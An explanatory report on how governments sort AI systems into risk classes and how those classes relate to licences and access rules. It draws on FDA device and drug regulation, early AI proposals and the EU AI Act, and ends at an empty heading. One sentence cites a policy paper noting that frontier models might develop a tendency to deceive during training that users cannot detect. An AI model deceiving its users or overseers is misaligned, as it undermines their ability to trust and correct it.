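# Risk classes for AI systems, and how they work with licensing and public access rules

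## What risk classes, licences and access rules are

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually start by sorting AI systems into risk classes, or tiers. A risk class is a category of systems that are subject to the same duties or conditions under a rule. A spam filter may be in a class with no duties, and software that helps officials decide asylum claims may be in a class with many. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, describes this risk-based approach as the dominant one worldwide. Risk classes often appear alongside licences and access rules. A licence is permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as training or selling a model. An access rule sets out who may use an AI system and on what conditions.

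Risk classes, licences and access rules serve different purposes, but people easily confuse them, partly because one statute can contain all three and partly because "high-risk" sounds like "forbidden". A risk class reflects legislators' judgement of how dangerous a system is. A licence is an authority's permission to make or sell the system. An access rule determines who may use a system that already exists and is lawful. A country could class a system as dangerous without requiring a licence for it, or license a model and let the company choose its customers.

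Three invented products illustrate the differences between risk classes, licences and access rules. A reading tutor listens to a child read aloud and suggests corrections. A ranking tool scores job applicants and gives the recruiter a list with the best matches first. A flaw-finder is a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) that can find unknown security holes in software. Here, "model" means the trained program itself, and "system" means the product that someone builds around one or more models.

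### What regulators look at when they sort

Use-based classification sorts a system by what it is used for, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The regulator mainly sees the purpose stated by the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market. The European Union's AI Act, which has four classes running from prohibited down to minimal risk, largely works this way. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the intended purpose as the starting point for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a provider cannot escape the class simply by adding a human who may overrule the system. On that reading, the ranking tool is high-risk even though recruiters are free to ignore its scores, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. The reading tutor is not high-risk if its feedback goes only to learners. If the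 publisher sells the same software as a tool whose reports help teachers set grades, it becomes high-risk.

The flaw-finder fits this method badly. Its provider can truthfully say its purpose is to help programmers repair their own code, and code repair is not one of the eight areas (education, employment, law enforcement and so on) the EU list draws from. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that the same security tools serve both attack and defence, so the stated purpose is a poor guide to the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, before anyone uses the model, and users have little means of detecting them.

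Capability-based classification sorts a model by what it can do. A regulator can measure this with tests, for instance by counting how many known holes the flaw-finder finds in a set of programs. It is easier to infer ability from the computing power used in training. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used 10²⁶.

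Compute is only a proxy for capability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is becoming less reliable. Their main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that worked through a problem at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding while almost certainly staying under the 10²⁶ threshold. Testing capabilities directly avoids this problem, but Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a model which falls below a capability threshold when regulators test it may pass it later, after a little more training or once it is connected to other software. Firms also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if their duties begin when they discover one.

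Developer-based classification sorts AI systems by the size or spending of the company that develops them, not by model or use. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour it for frontier AI, and their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose models. Regulators can apply it by checking company accounts, which change more slowly than models do. It also covers dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method. However, it misses small companies with dangerous products. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to how the law should govern other developers if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading firms. A spending threshold also doesn't distinguish a flaw-finder from a reading tutor made by the same firm, so the duties it triggers have to make that distinction.

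Legislators can combine these methods. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) says the law of that name regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. So if the publisher builds its reading tutor on another company's frontier model, the tutor can be in the lowest risk class while the company that trained the model has the heavier duties.

On any of these bases, a class is a judgement made in advance. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the legislator and the Commission set the EU's levels from the top down, using an abstract assessment. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no major framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. "High-risk" is therefore a legal label that two competent regulators could apply differently to the same product.

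### From no duty to a ban

The practical effect of a class depends on the duties attached to it. They run from nothing at all to outright prohibition.

| Step | What the developer must do | Can it go ahead without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Obey the general law | Yes |
| Disclosure | Give the public or users certain facts | Yes |
| Registration | File details with an authority | Yes, after filing |
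| Conformity assessment | Establish before sale that the product meets legal requirements | Yes, if the developer may do the check itself |
| Licence | Apply, then wait for a decision | No |
| Ban | Refrain from the activity | No, and no approval is available |

Registration and licensing both begin with a form, but Guha and colleagues distinguish them by what the authority does next. Registration lets the government monitor an activity and react when something goes wrong, whereas a licence normally requires an official to review the case and deliberate before approving it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, includes registration of frontier models in the legal groundwork now needed for AI. Most such proposals would make it unlawful to operate an unregistered model. The government would learn who had built the flaw-finder, how large it was and what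 data went into it, but no official would have approved it.

The important change along this scale is whether an activity is allowed by default. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of American permits in general, places the change from "permitted until prohibited" to "prohibited until permitted" between general and specific permits. An agency issues a general permit in advance for a whole category of activity, and people may proceed unless the agency withdraws it. A specific permit requires an application and a decision on that one case. For AI, disclosure and registration rules allow an activity by default, while a licensing rule prohibits it until a licence is granted.

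Conformity assessment is a check, by the provider or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements before sale. A provider that checks its own ranking tool has work to do, but nobody else can refuse approval. This self-checking is one of the complaints against the AI Act. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Where an outside body must approve the product, the check begins to work like a licence, because the provider needs someone else's approval.

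A rule's name is a poor guide to whether it works as a licence. American pesticide "registration" involves a government evaluation and an approval, so Guha and colleagues treat it as effectively a licence. They also note that a disclosure duty can be so expensive to meet that it works as a licence or even a ban. A more dependable test is whether the developer may go ahead if it files its papers and hears nothing back. If it may, the activity is still allowed unless forbidden.

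Biber and Ruhl argue that a legislator has reason to reverse the default and require case-by-case permission when the possible harms or benefits are large and well-chosen conditions can change them. A general permit makes more sense where each instance matters little. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for any remedy to arrive in time. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure can be both, so the flaw-finder is a plausible candidate for a licence. The ranking tool causes harm more slowly. EU law puts it on the conformity-assessment step, with the rules for such uses due to apply from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's draft, a high-risk classification does not prohibit use. The reading tutor can stay at or near the bottom step.

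### Who may use a system

"Access" covers several very different arrangements. Protection from restriction is a right that limits how far government may stop people using AI, without obliging anyone to supply it. With this right, a parent could challenge an official order against the reading tutor, but could not make the publisher keep selling it. An access guarantee is a duty on government or a company to make some AI available to everyone. Under such a guarantee, the parent could insist on being supplied with AI, and someone would have to pay for it.

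Managed access means supplying a capability only to approved users, checking their identity, logging their use and keeping the power to withdraw access. It suits the flaw-finder because people who maintain widely used software could apply to use the model, and the company could cut off a customer whose logs began to look like preparation for an attack. A company may adopt managed access voluntarily or because a licence requires it, but in both cases it has to keep control of the model. If a developer releases a model with open weights, meaning it publishes the parameters so that anyone can download, run and change the model, it cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

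Some proposals tie access directly to class. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow broad and even anonymous use of deliberately limited systems for learning, have users of stronger research systems register, and reserve frontier AI for vetted organisations and purposes. The designers of such a scheme have to specify which access rules apply to each class, because the classification alone does not determine them.

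*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that the lowest risk class in EU law is a residual category, which holds whatever the legislator did not place elsewhere. The Act imposes no mandatory requirements on this class and only encourages following voluntary codes. The publisher of the reading tutor is therefore free of certain duties, but no child gains a right to use the tutor. The publisher may charge more than most families can afford, sell it only to private schools or shut it down next year, and a school may keep it off its tablets, without changing the tutor's risk class. Anyone who wants a different outcome needs a separate rule, either a protection from restriction, which binds the public authority, or an access guarantee, which binds whoever is to supply the tutor.

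A high risk class does not remove access either. Any employer may buy the ranking tool once its provider has met the requirements. The applicants have the most at stake, but they never use the tool, so an access guarantee would not help them. Their protection has to come from the duties on the provider and the employer.

### When the sorting goes wrong

Over-classification puts a harmless system in too high a risk class, and under-classification puts a dangerous one in too low a class. The two errors harm different people.

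If a legislator required a licence for all AI in education, including the reading tutor, the publisher would pay first, and then usually its customers, since Curl and Rozenshtein expect developers to pass on compliance costs. Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the cost of a permit is fixed, which burdens small firms most and favours firms that have been through the process before. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* gives the same warning about AI licences. Children also lose out if a tutor never reaches the market, and this loss is the hardest to see. A broadly drafted bill can also cause over-classification. Ball and Ramakrishnan read HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, as covering so many minor decisions that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have owed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

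When an AI system is put in too low a risk class, its victims bear the consequences. The provider of the ranking tool might pass it off as software that only puts CVs into a standard format, a preparatory task that the Commission's draft would exempt. Each rejected applicant would lose perhaps one interview, and few would ever learn that a score was the cause. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that harms that are small for each person but large in total seldom justify a lawsuit, so a legal system that relies on compensation afterwards will tend to undercompensate victims. If the flaw-finder is put in too low a class, the harm falls on those who run the vulnerable software, most of whom will never have used the model.

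With a given test, a regulator can usually put fewer dangerous systems in the low class only by putting more harmless ones in the high class, and vice versa. When dangerous systems are rare, even an accurate test will put many harmless ones in the high class. A regulator can also classify a system correctly but set the wrong access rules. A system that finds software flaws belongs near the top of any sensible risk scale, but if the authorities ban all use of it, maintainers lose a tool they could have used to repair their software, while an attacker with a similar model from elsewhere can still look for flaws.

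## Early models for AI risk classes: devices, medicines and permits, to 2020

Regulators sorted medical products into risk classes, and sometimes misjudged their risks, decades before anyone proposed risk classes for AI. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds it unsurprising that American and European lawmakers turned to risk regulation for AI, since AI's harms arguably strain a system that relies on liability. Early AI proposals borrowed openly from medical regulation, which has also existed long enough for researchers to measure how a risk class affects the products in it.

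### Device classes and the route to market

Congress brought medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1976. The FDA classifies generic types of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and each new product of that type must meet the requirements of its class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) describes the usual route to market for each class. The maker of a Class I (low-risk) device generally has only to register its facility. For a Class II (moderate-risk) device, the maker typically files a "510(k)" submission to argue that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A Class III (high-risk) device generally requires premarket approval, backed by clinical evidence. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, in which the 510(k) route cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months, while premarket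 approval cost $75 million.

Class III is a licensing rule. Makers of Class II devices must also wait for FDA clearance, so Class II is a licensing rule too, though a lighter one. A 510(k) submission mainly compares a device with its predecessor, and in 2011 the US Institute of Medicine criticised this comparison as insufficient to assure safety.

A very new kind of device starts in Class III, the highest class, because nobody yet knows its risks. Since 1997, its maker has been able to petition for a lower class by showing that best practices will keep it safe and effective. The EU's AI Act does the opposite and puts systems that fit no other class in the lowest one.

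### What happened when devices moved to a lower class

The FDA sometimes moves a device type down a class as evidence about its risks accumulates. Rogers used these moves to estimate the effects of the classes. The study covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I after 1996.

The method compares the change in each reclassified device type with the change over the same years in types whose class stayed the same. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference is the effect of the new class. Rogers tried three comparison groups: types that the FDA reclassified later, types that treat similar ailments, and types with similar earlier records. Before reclassification, the reclassified devices showed no sign of diverging from these groups.

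| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and device submissions up 140–337% | Patents up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, with a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

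Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. Before the move from Class III to II, a typical device type attracted 0.1 new firms a year, so a 600% rise means going from about one newcomer a decade to about seven. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution makes the same comparison for an earlier version of the results in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. There, the flow of new devices rises by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, with roughly 30% of the increase coming from new entrants. Submissions rose by roughly 850% among firms with the least experience of the FDA, against about 50% among the most experienced. That fits the warning that permits favour firms which have been through the process before.

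The price results are less stable. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that prices fell by roughly 35% after moves from Class III to II, but this effect is absent from the 2025 version. The 32% fall after moves from Class II to I is based on 15 device types that a language model matched to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%.

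Serious safety events fell after devices moved to Class I, which is surprising because less review would be expected to lead to more injuries. Rogers attributes the fall mainly to liability. A company could often use FDA review of its device as a defence in court, and it lost that defence when the review requirement was removed. In support of this explanation, safety improved more among large firms, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. Safety also did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had already lost the defence.

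These results don't show that lighter review would be safe for a device picked at random, because the FDA chose established types that looked less risky than others in their class and whose ways of failing were mostly known. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to II stops worsening safety once the type has been on the market for about 30 years. The equivalent point for Class II to I is about 63 years. The 30-year figure is rough because it rests on only a dozen FDA-initiated moves out of Class III. Still, the study gives reasonable support for moving mature products down a class where injured people can sue a company that is able to pay.

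### Medicines and who may buy them

Drug law requires premarket review and also has a separate rule on who may obtain an approved product, which device classes mostly lack. Aaron (2023), in *The Fall of FDA Review*, calls premarket review the FDA's core function and says Congress has prohibited all marketing of products such as drugs until the agency approves an application. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, traces this power to a disaster in 1937, when a Tennessee manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing the result for toxicity. Over a hundred people died, most of them children, and the following year Congress authorised review before sale.

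Until 1938 Americans could buy any non-narcotic drug without a prescription. Since 1951 a federal statute has required a prescription for drugs that are unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision, because of their toxicity, the way patients must take them or the other measures that treatment requires. Stores may sell other drugs over the counter. The same substance can fall into both classes, depending on its strength. Americans can buy 200-milligram ibuprofen tablets at a supermarket but need a prescription for stronger ones.

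So the company needs permission to sell, and for some drugs the customer needs permission to buy. Cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which people can use to make methamphetamine, fall in between. Under a 2005 law, American buyers need no prescription but must show identification, sign a logbook and stay under a quantity limit. Of all the rules for medicines, this one looks most like managed access to an AI model, because its purpose is to protect other people from what the buyer might do.

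Over-the-counter status is the closest equivalent in drug law to a low risk class for AI. Neither guarantees access. For example, a manufacturer can still raise the price of an over-the-counter drug or stop making it.

Access rules also need to cover products that are still being tested. Tutt recounts how the American company that wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, distributed tens of thousands of doses before formally applying for approval. The 1938 law let doctors give patients an unapproved drug as long as they called it an experiment. Congress soon closed this loophole with strict rules for clinical trials.

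### The first schemes for AI

Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* first appeared in 2012. Its 2022 version sorts AI by capability into four levels and states whether the developer needs a permit at each level. Level A systems respond to queries and commands using internal data, and need no permit. Level B systems also draw on outside sources such as the internet, and a permit is optional. Level C systems also operate with minimal human intervention, and the permit is listed as "optional/mandatory". Level D covers long-term autonomy, self-replication, recursive self-improvement (a system that repeatedly makes itself more capable) and intelligence beyond the human level, and a permit is mandatory.

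These features are a poor measure of ordinary danger. A reading tutor that looks up words online and a flaw-finding tool that consults a public software database would both reach Level B if a person supervised each. It is also unclear why a developer would apply for an optional permit unless something else depended on having one.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which an agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies would have a reason to apply because certification would limit their liability. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. For an uncertified system, liability would be strict, so the victim would not have to prove fault. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover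 the full damages from any company in the chain from developer to operator.

To get the certificate, a company would give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. The agency could limit a certificate to particular settings or require safety procedures. It would also write rules for testing before certification, and tests that followed them would be exempt from strict liability. Scherer suggests that the rules might bar such tests on networked computers or on systems above a certain level of computing power. This is an early example of a compute threshold, though it is meant to keep testing safe rather than to assign models to risk classes.

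The scheme somewhat resembles what Rogers found for devices, where the threat of lawsuits seems to have partly substituted for review. It has the same weakness. A small developer with few assets might skip certification and go bankrupt after an accident. Joint liability helps, because the victim can pursue a richer distributor or operator. Scherer also proposes a compensation fund for cases where every responsible company is insolvent, but it would cover only certified systems. He concedes that a rigorous approval regime like the FDA's might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

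Tutt wanted an agency with that harder power. He thought machine-learning systems resembled complex drugs because even experts struggle to predict or explain their failures, and he expected courts to correct those failures too slowly. His agency could sort algorithms from Type 0, which follow a fixed set of instructions, through Type 2, the "black box" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, to Type 4, which can recursively improve themselves. Most algorithms would face no federal scrutiny, and only certain algorithms in certain applications would need approval before deployment.

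He gave examples of measurable standards. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, with 95% statistical confidence. A tool that screens job applicants could not under-represent any protected group in its favoured pool by more than 20%. Unlike a bare label of "high-risk", such a standard sets a test that the screening tool can pass or fail.

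But opacity is a poor measure of danger. A reading tutor built on speech recognition and a system that steers a car are probably both Type 2 black boxes. Tutt therefore makes approval depend on the application as well as the type, so his scheme classifies systems by both capability and use. The agency he proposes could approve a driving system for motorways only and penalise "off-label" use elsewhere. This is stricter than American medicine, where doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA never reviewed.

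AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that such an agency could lead to "check-box certification" that distracts from existing enforcement powers and gives industry a chance to capture the regulator.

### Governments adopt levels

Canada's federal government applied risk classes to its own use of automation. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. Answers about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision produce a raw impact score, and answers about consultation and safeguards produce a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score.

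The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75%. Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible, and Level IV is for very high impacts that are irreversible and perpetual. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and at Level IV the department also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. A system with a raw score of 54% starts in Level III, but enough safeguards can bring it below 50% and into Level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. The arithmetic can be checked, which is an advantage over a one-word label. But the department answers the questions itself, and near a boundary a few answers that understate the risk could change its duties.

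Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an advisory body that the federal government had set up the year before, recommended a scheme with five levels of "criticality". It would cover companies as well as the state.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the law could require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond ordinary product-quality rules |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, transparency, checks after release |
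| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, constant oversight through a live connection to the system |
| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban |

Criticality combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the harm to society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of individual harms. The Data Ethics Commission also wanted assessors to consider whether the state or a private company runs the system, and how much market power that company has, so the same software could belong in different classes depending on who runs it.

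Licences first appear in the middle of this pyramid, where the Data Ethics Commission said only that they "may be justified". The Commission called equitable access an urgent task in its general principles, but the access rights in its levels concern information for people affected by a decision. No level requires anyone to make a harmless system available.

In February 2020 the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* cut the number of classes to two. An application would generally be high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also likely to create significant risk. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare would be on the list, but a scheduling fault would not normally justify legislation.

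The European Commission made exceptions because the two-part test would have missed some worrying uses. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. This exception would have covered the ranking tool. It would probably not have covered the reading tutor, since education was not among the example sectors. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)* lists a mandatory conformity assessment before marketing as a core element of the plan for high-risk applications. Other applications would face only voluntary requirements on top of existing law. The think tank cep approved of limiting the mandatory rules to high-risk applications, but objected that companies could not tell when a risk counted as "significant".

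### Where the comparison with drugs and devices fails

Drug and device reviewers examine a product for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Tutt recognised part of this problem. He noted that others could copy and modify an algorithm for applications its author never imagined, and he wanted one central agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane. Such an agency would settle who does the reviewing, but it would still need to know what to test. Deaths per mile is a sensible measure for a driving system, but there is no equivalent for a model that tutors children, ranks applicants and finds security holes. The German and European schemes mostly avoided the problem by classifying applications, which leaves nobody responsible for checking the underlying model.

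Models also change after release, while an approved tablet keeps the same composition. The European Commission acknowledged in 2020 that product-safety law focused mainly on risks present when a product reached the market, and that updates and machine learning could create new risks later. Comparing each new version of a model with the last, as in a 510(k) submission, would be quick, but similar design is weak evidence of similar ability because a little more training can push a model past a capability threshold.

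Evidence about device safety also builds up slowly. Rogers could study safety because the FDA keeps a database of roughly 9.7 million reports about devices, and a device can safely leave Class III at an estimated age of about 30 years. Developers often replace a frontier model within a year. If a regulator started every novel model in the top class and waited for a comparable record, it would hardly ever move a model down while people still wanted to use it.

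Prescriptions are hard to copy for AI because they depend on a profession that examines the patient and weighs the drug's benefit against its harm, mostly to that same patient. AI has no such profession, and a system that finds flaws could hurt people who are usually strangers to its user. The pseudoephedrine logbook fits better, but it works because each box runs out and the buyer has to come back for more. If a model's weights are open, one approved buyer can give copies to everyone else.

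Liability may carry over to AI least well of all. A patient can usually find out who made a failed implant, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attackers used, or whether they used one. Liability seems to have made Class I devices safer, but it would therefore put little pressure on the model's developer.

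## The risk classes of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, replacing the two risk classes in its white paper with four. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the law's history, lists them as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk, and low- or minimal-risk systems. The proposal had no separate class for general-purpose models. Negotiators had added one by the time they agreed on a compromise text, which European Sources Online dates to 9 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

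The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the articles with the latest changes marked. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A provider finds its system's class by working through a series of legal tests, starting with the bans, and doesn't have to calculate probability or severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has never presented a specific method for the calculation.

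Those tests don't apply to some software. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so a spreadsheet that sorts job applicants by years of experience is not an AI system. Article 2 also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built solely for scientific research. Being based abroad does not exempt a company. If an American firm runs the ranking tool on servers in Ohio and an employer in Lyon uses the scores, the Act applies to both companies.

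### Banned practices

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. Four prohibit systems that manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, score people on their social behaviour, or predict from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The other four, which mostly concern faces and bodies, prohibit building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion, and live face recognition by police in public places.

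Most of these bans have conditions, so the type of product rarely determines whether a system is banned. The ban on manipulation, for instance, applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur therefore expects a case-by-case assessment. The ranking tool passes this step if it scores applicants on their qualifications. A version that also read their emotions from video interviews would probably not pass, because Article 5 allows emotion recognition in the workplace only for medical or safety reasons.

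In July 2026 an amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and work differently from the older ones. A general image generator is banned if users can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The provider can therefore take its product out of the banned class by adding such measures.

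Police may use live face recognition only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate people suspected of serious offences listed in the Act. Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency police may start at once, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses they must stop and delete the results. This authorisation is a licence in the strict sense, but it covers a single operation and not the software itself.

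The bans took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

### High risk through a regulated product

If a system is not banned, its provider next checks whether it is high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* gives medical devices, toys and radio equipment as examples.

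The Act relies on classifications in older laws. Software that reads chest scans is a medical device, and if EU device law requires an outside check, the software is high-risk under the AI Act. If device law puts the software in a class that makers may certify themselves, it does not become high-risk on this basis.

The 2024 text defined "safety component" loosely. Since the 2026 amendment, a component that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would count as a safety component, but a voice assistant normally would not.

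For some products, the high-risk label has little direct effect. Aircraft and agricultural vehicles are in a separate part of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts them from nearly all of the Act, leaving the EU to add similar requirements to the law on each product. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group.

The ranking tool is not a regulated product or a safety component, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it.

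### High risk through a listed use

Annex III covers systems that could harm people without being part of a dangerous product. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #2* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists its eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
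- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Annex III names particular high-risk uses within each of these areas, sometimes in very exact terms, so a system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of them. The law-enforcement entries, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include systems that help police assess the risk that someone will offend, provided the assessment is not based solely on profiling. These systems are lawful with the required paperwork, but Article 5 bans those that rely solely on profiling.

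The employment entries include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the ranking tool is on the list. Its provider cannot avoid this by wording the manual carefully, because Article 3 defines the intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. A brochure offering recruiters the five best candidates therefore counts toward the intended purpose, even if the manual describes a general document sorter.

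Freshfields explains that under Article 25, anyone who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, or puts their own name on a high-risk system, takes on the provider's obligations. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider has to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

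### Leaving the high-risk class

A system on the Annex III list can still fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces the 2024 text of Article 6(3), which exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Meeting any one of four conditions is enough. The recruitment examples below are illustrations.

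| Condition in Article 6(3) | A possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Separating CVs from cover letters in a shared inbox |
| Improving work that a person has already completed | Polishing an interview report that a recruiter has written |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions, with proper human review | Flagging a finished shortlist that ignores the firm's usual criteria |
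| A task that prepares for an assessment | Converting CVs to a standard layout |

The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. The ranking tool does this with every applicant, so it would remain high-risk even if, as its provider might argue, the scores were only preparation for a recruiter's assessment. A program that converts CVs without judging them doesn't profile anyone and can use the exception.

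The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to a national authority on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. No official has to agree before the product goes on sale. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns that this leaves room for "risk hacking", in which providers adjust the assessment to reach a lower class.

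### How the Commission can change the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or modify an entry, without a new law. The use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change by objecting within three months.

The Commission must consider eleven criteria. Some concern the people affected, such as whether they can realistically opt out and whether the user of the system has power over them. Job applicants, for example, cannot realistically opt out, and the employer using the system has power over them. Other criteria include how many people the system could harm, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, and whether existing law already offers protection or redress.

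The criteria also include the system's benefits, so a very useful system could stay off the list partly for that reason. This is one of the few places in the Act where usefulness affects a system's class. The reward goes only to the provider, who avoids the high-risk duties.

The Commission can also delete an entry if the systems no longer pose significant risks and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. This resembles the FDA's power to move a type of device to a lower class. But the Commission cannot add a ninth area. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover the flaw-finder, which fits none of the existing eight.

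### Transparency duties and the remaining systems

Article 50 sets transparency duties for providers and users of certain AI systems. People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Further duties apply to deepfakes, to emotion recognition and biometric categorisation where these are lawful, and to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Freshfields notes exceptions, including some for criminal investigations.

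The Bundesnetzagentur calls this "limited risk" and counts it as one of four levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* leaves it out, because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct risk level. Their argument has merit, since these duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. If the ranking tool interviewed applicants through a chatbot, its provider would have to meet both sets of duties. "Limited risk" is better understood as extra duties for systems with certain features, whatever their risk class.

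All other AI systems, including spam filters, product suggestions and most computer games, fall into the residual class. Apart from voluntary codes, only one general duty in the Act applies to this class. Article 4 requires companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2024 version required them to ensure "a sufficient level" of understanding, as far as they could, but the 2026 amendment removed that standard. Data-protection, consumer and product-safety law still apply in full.

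### General-purpose models

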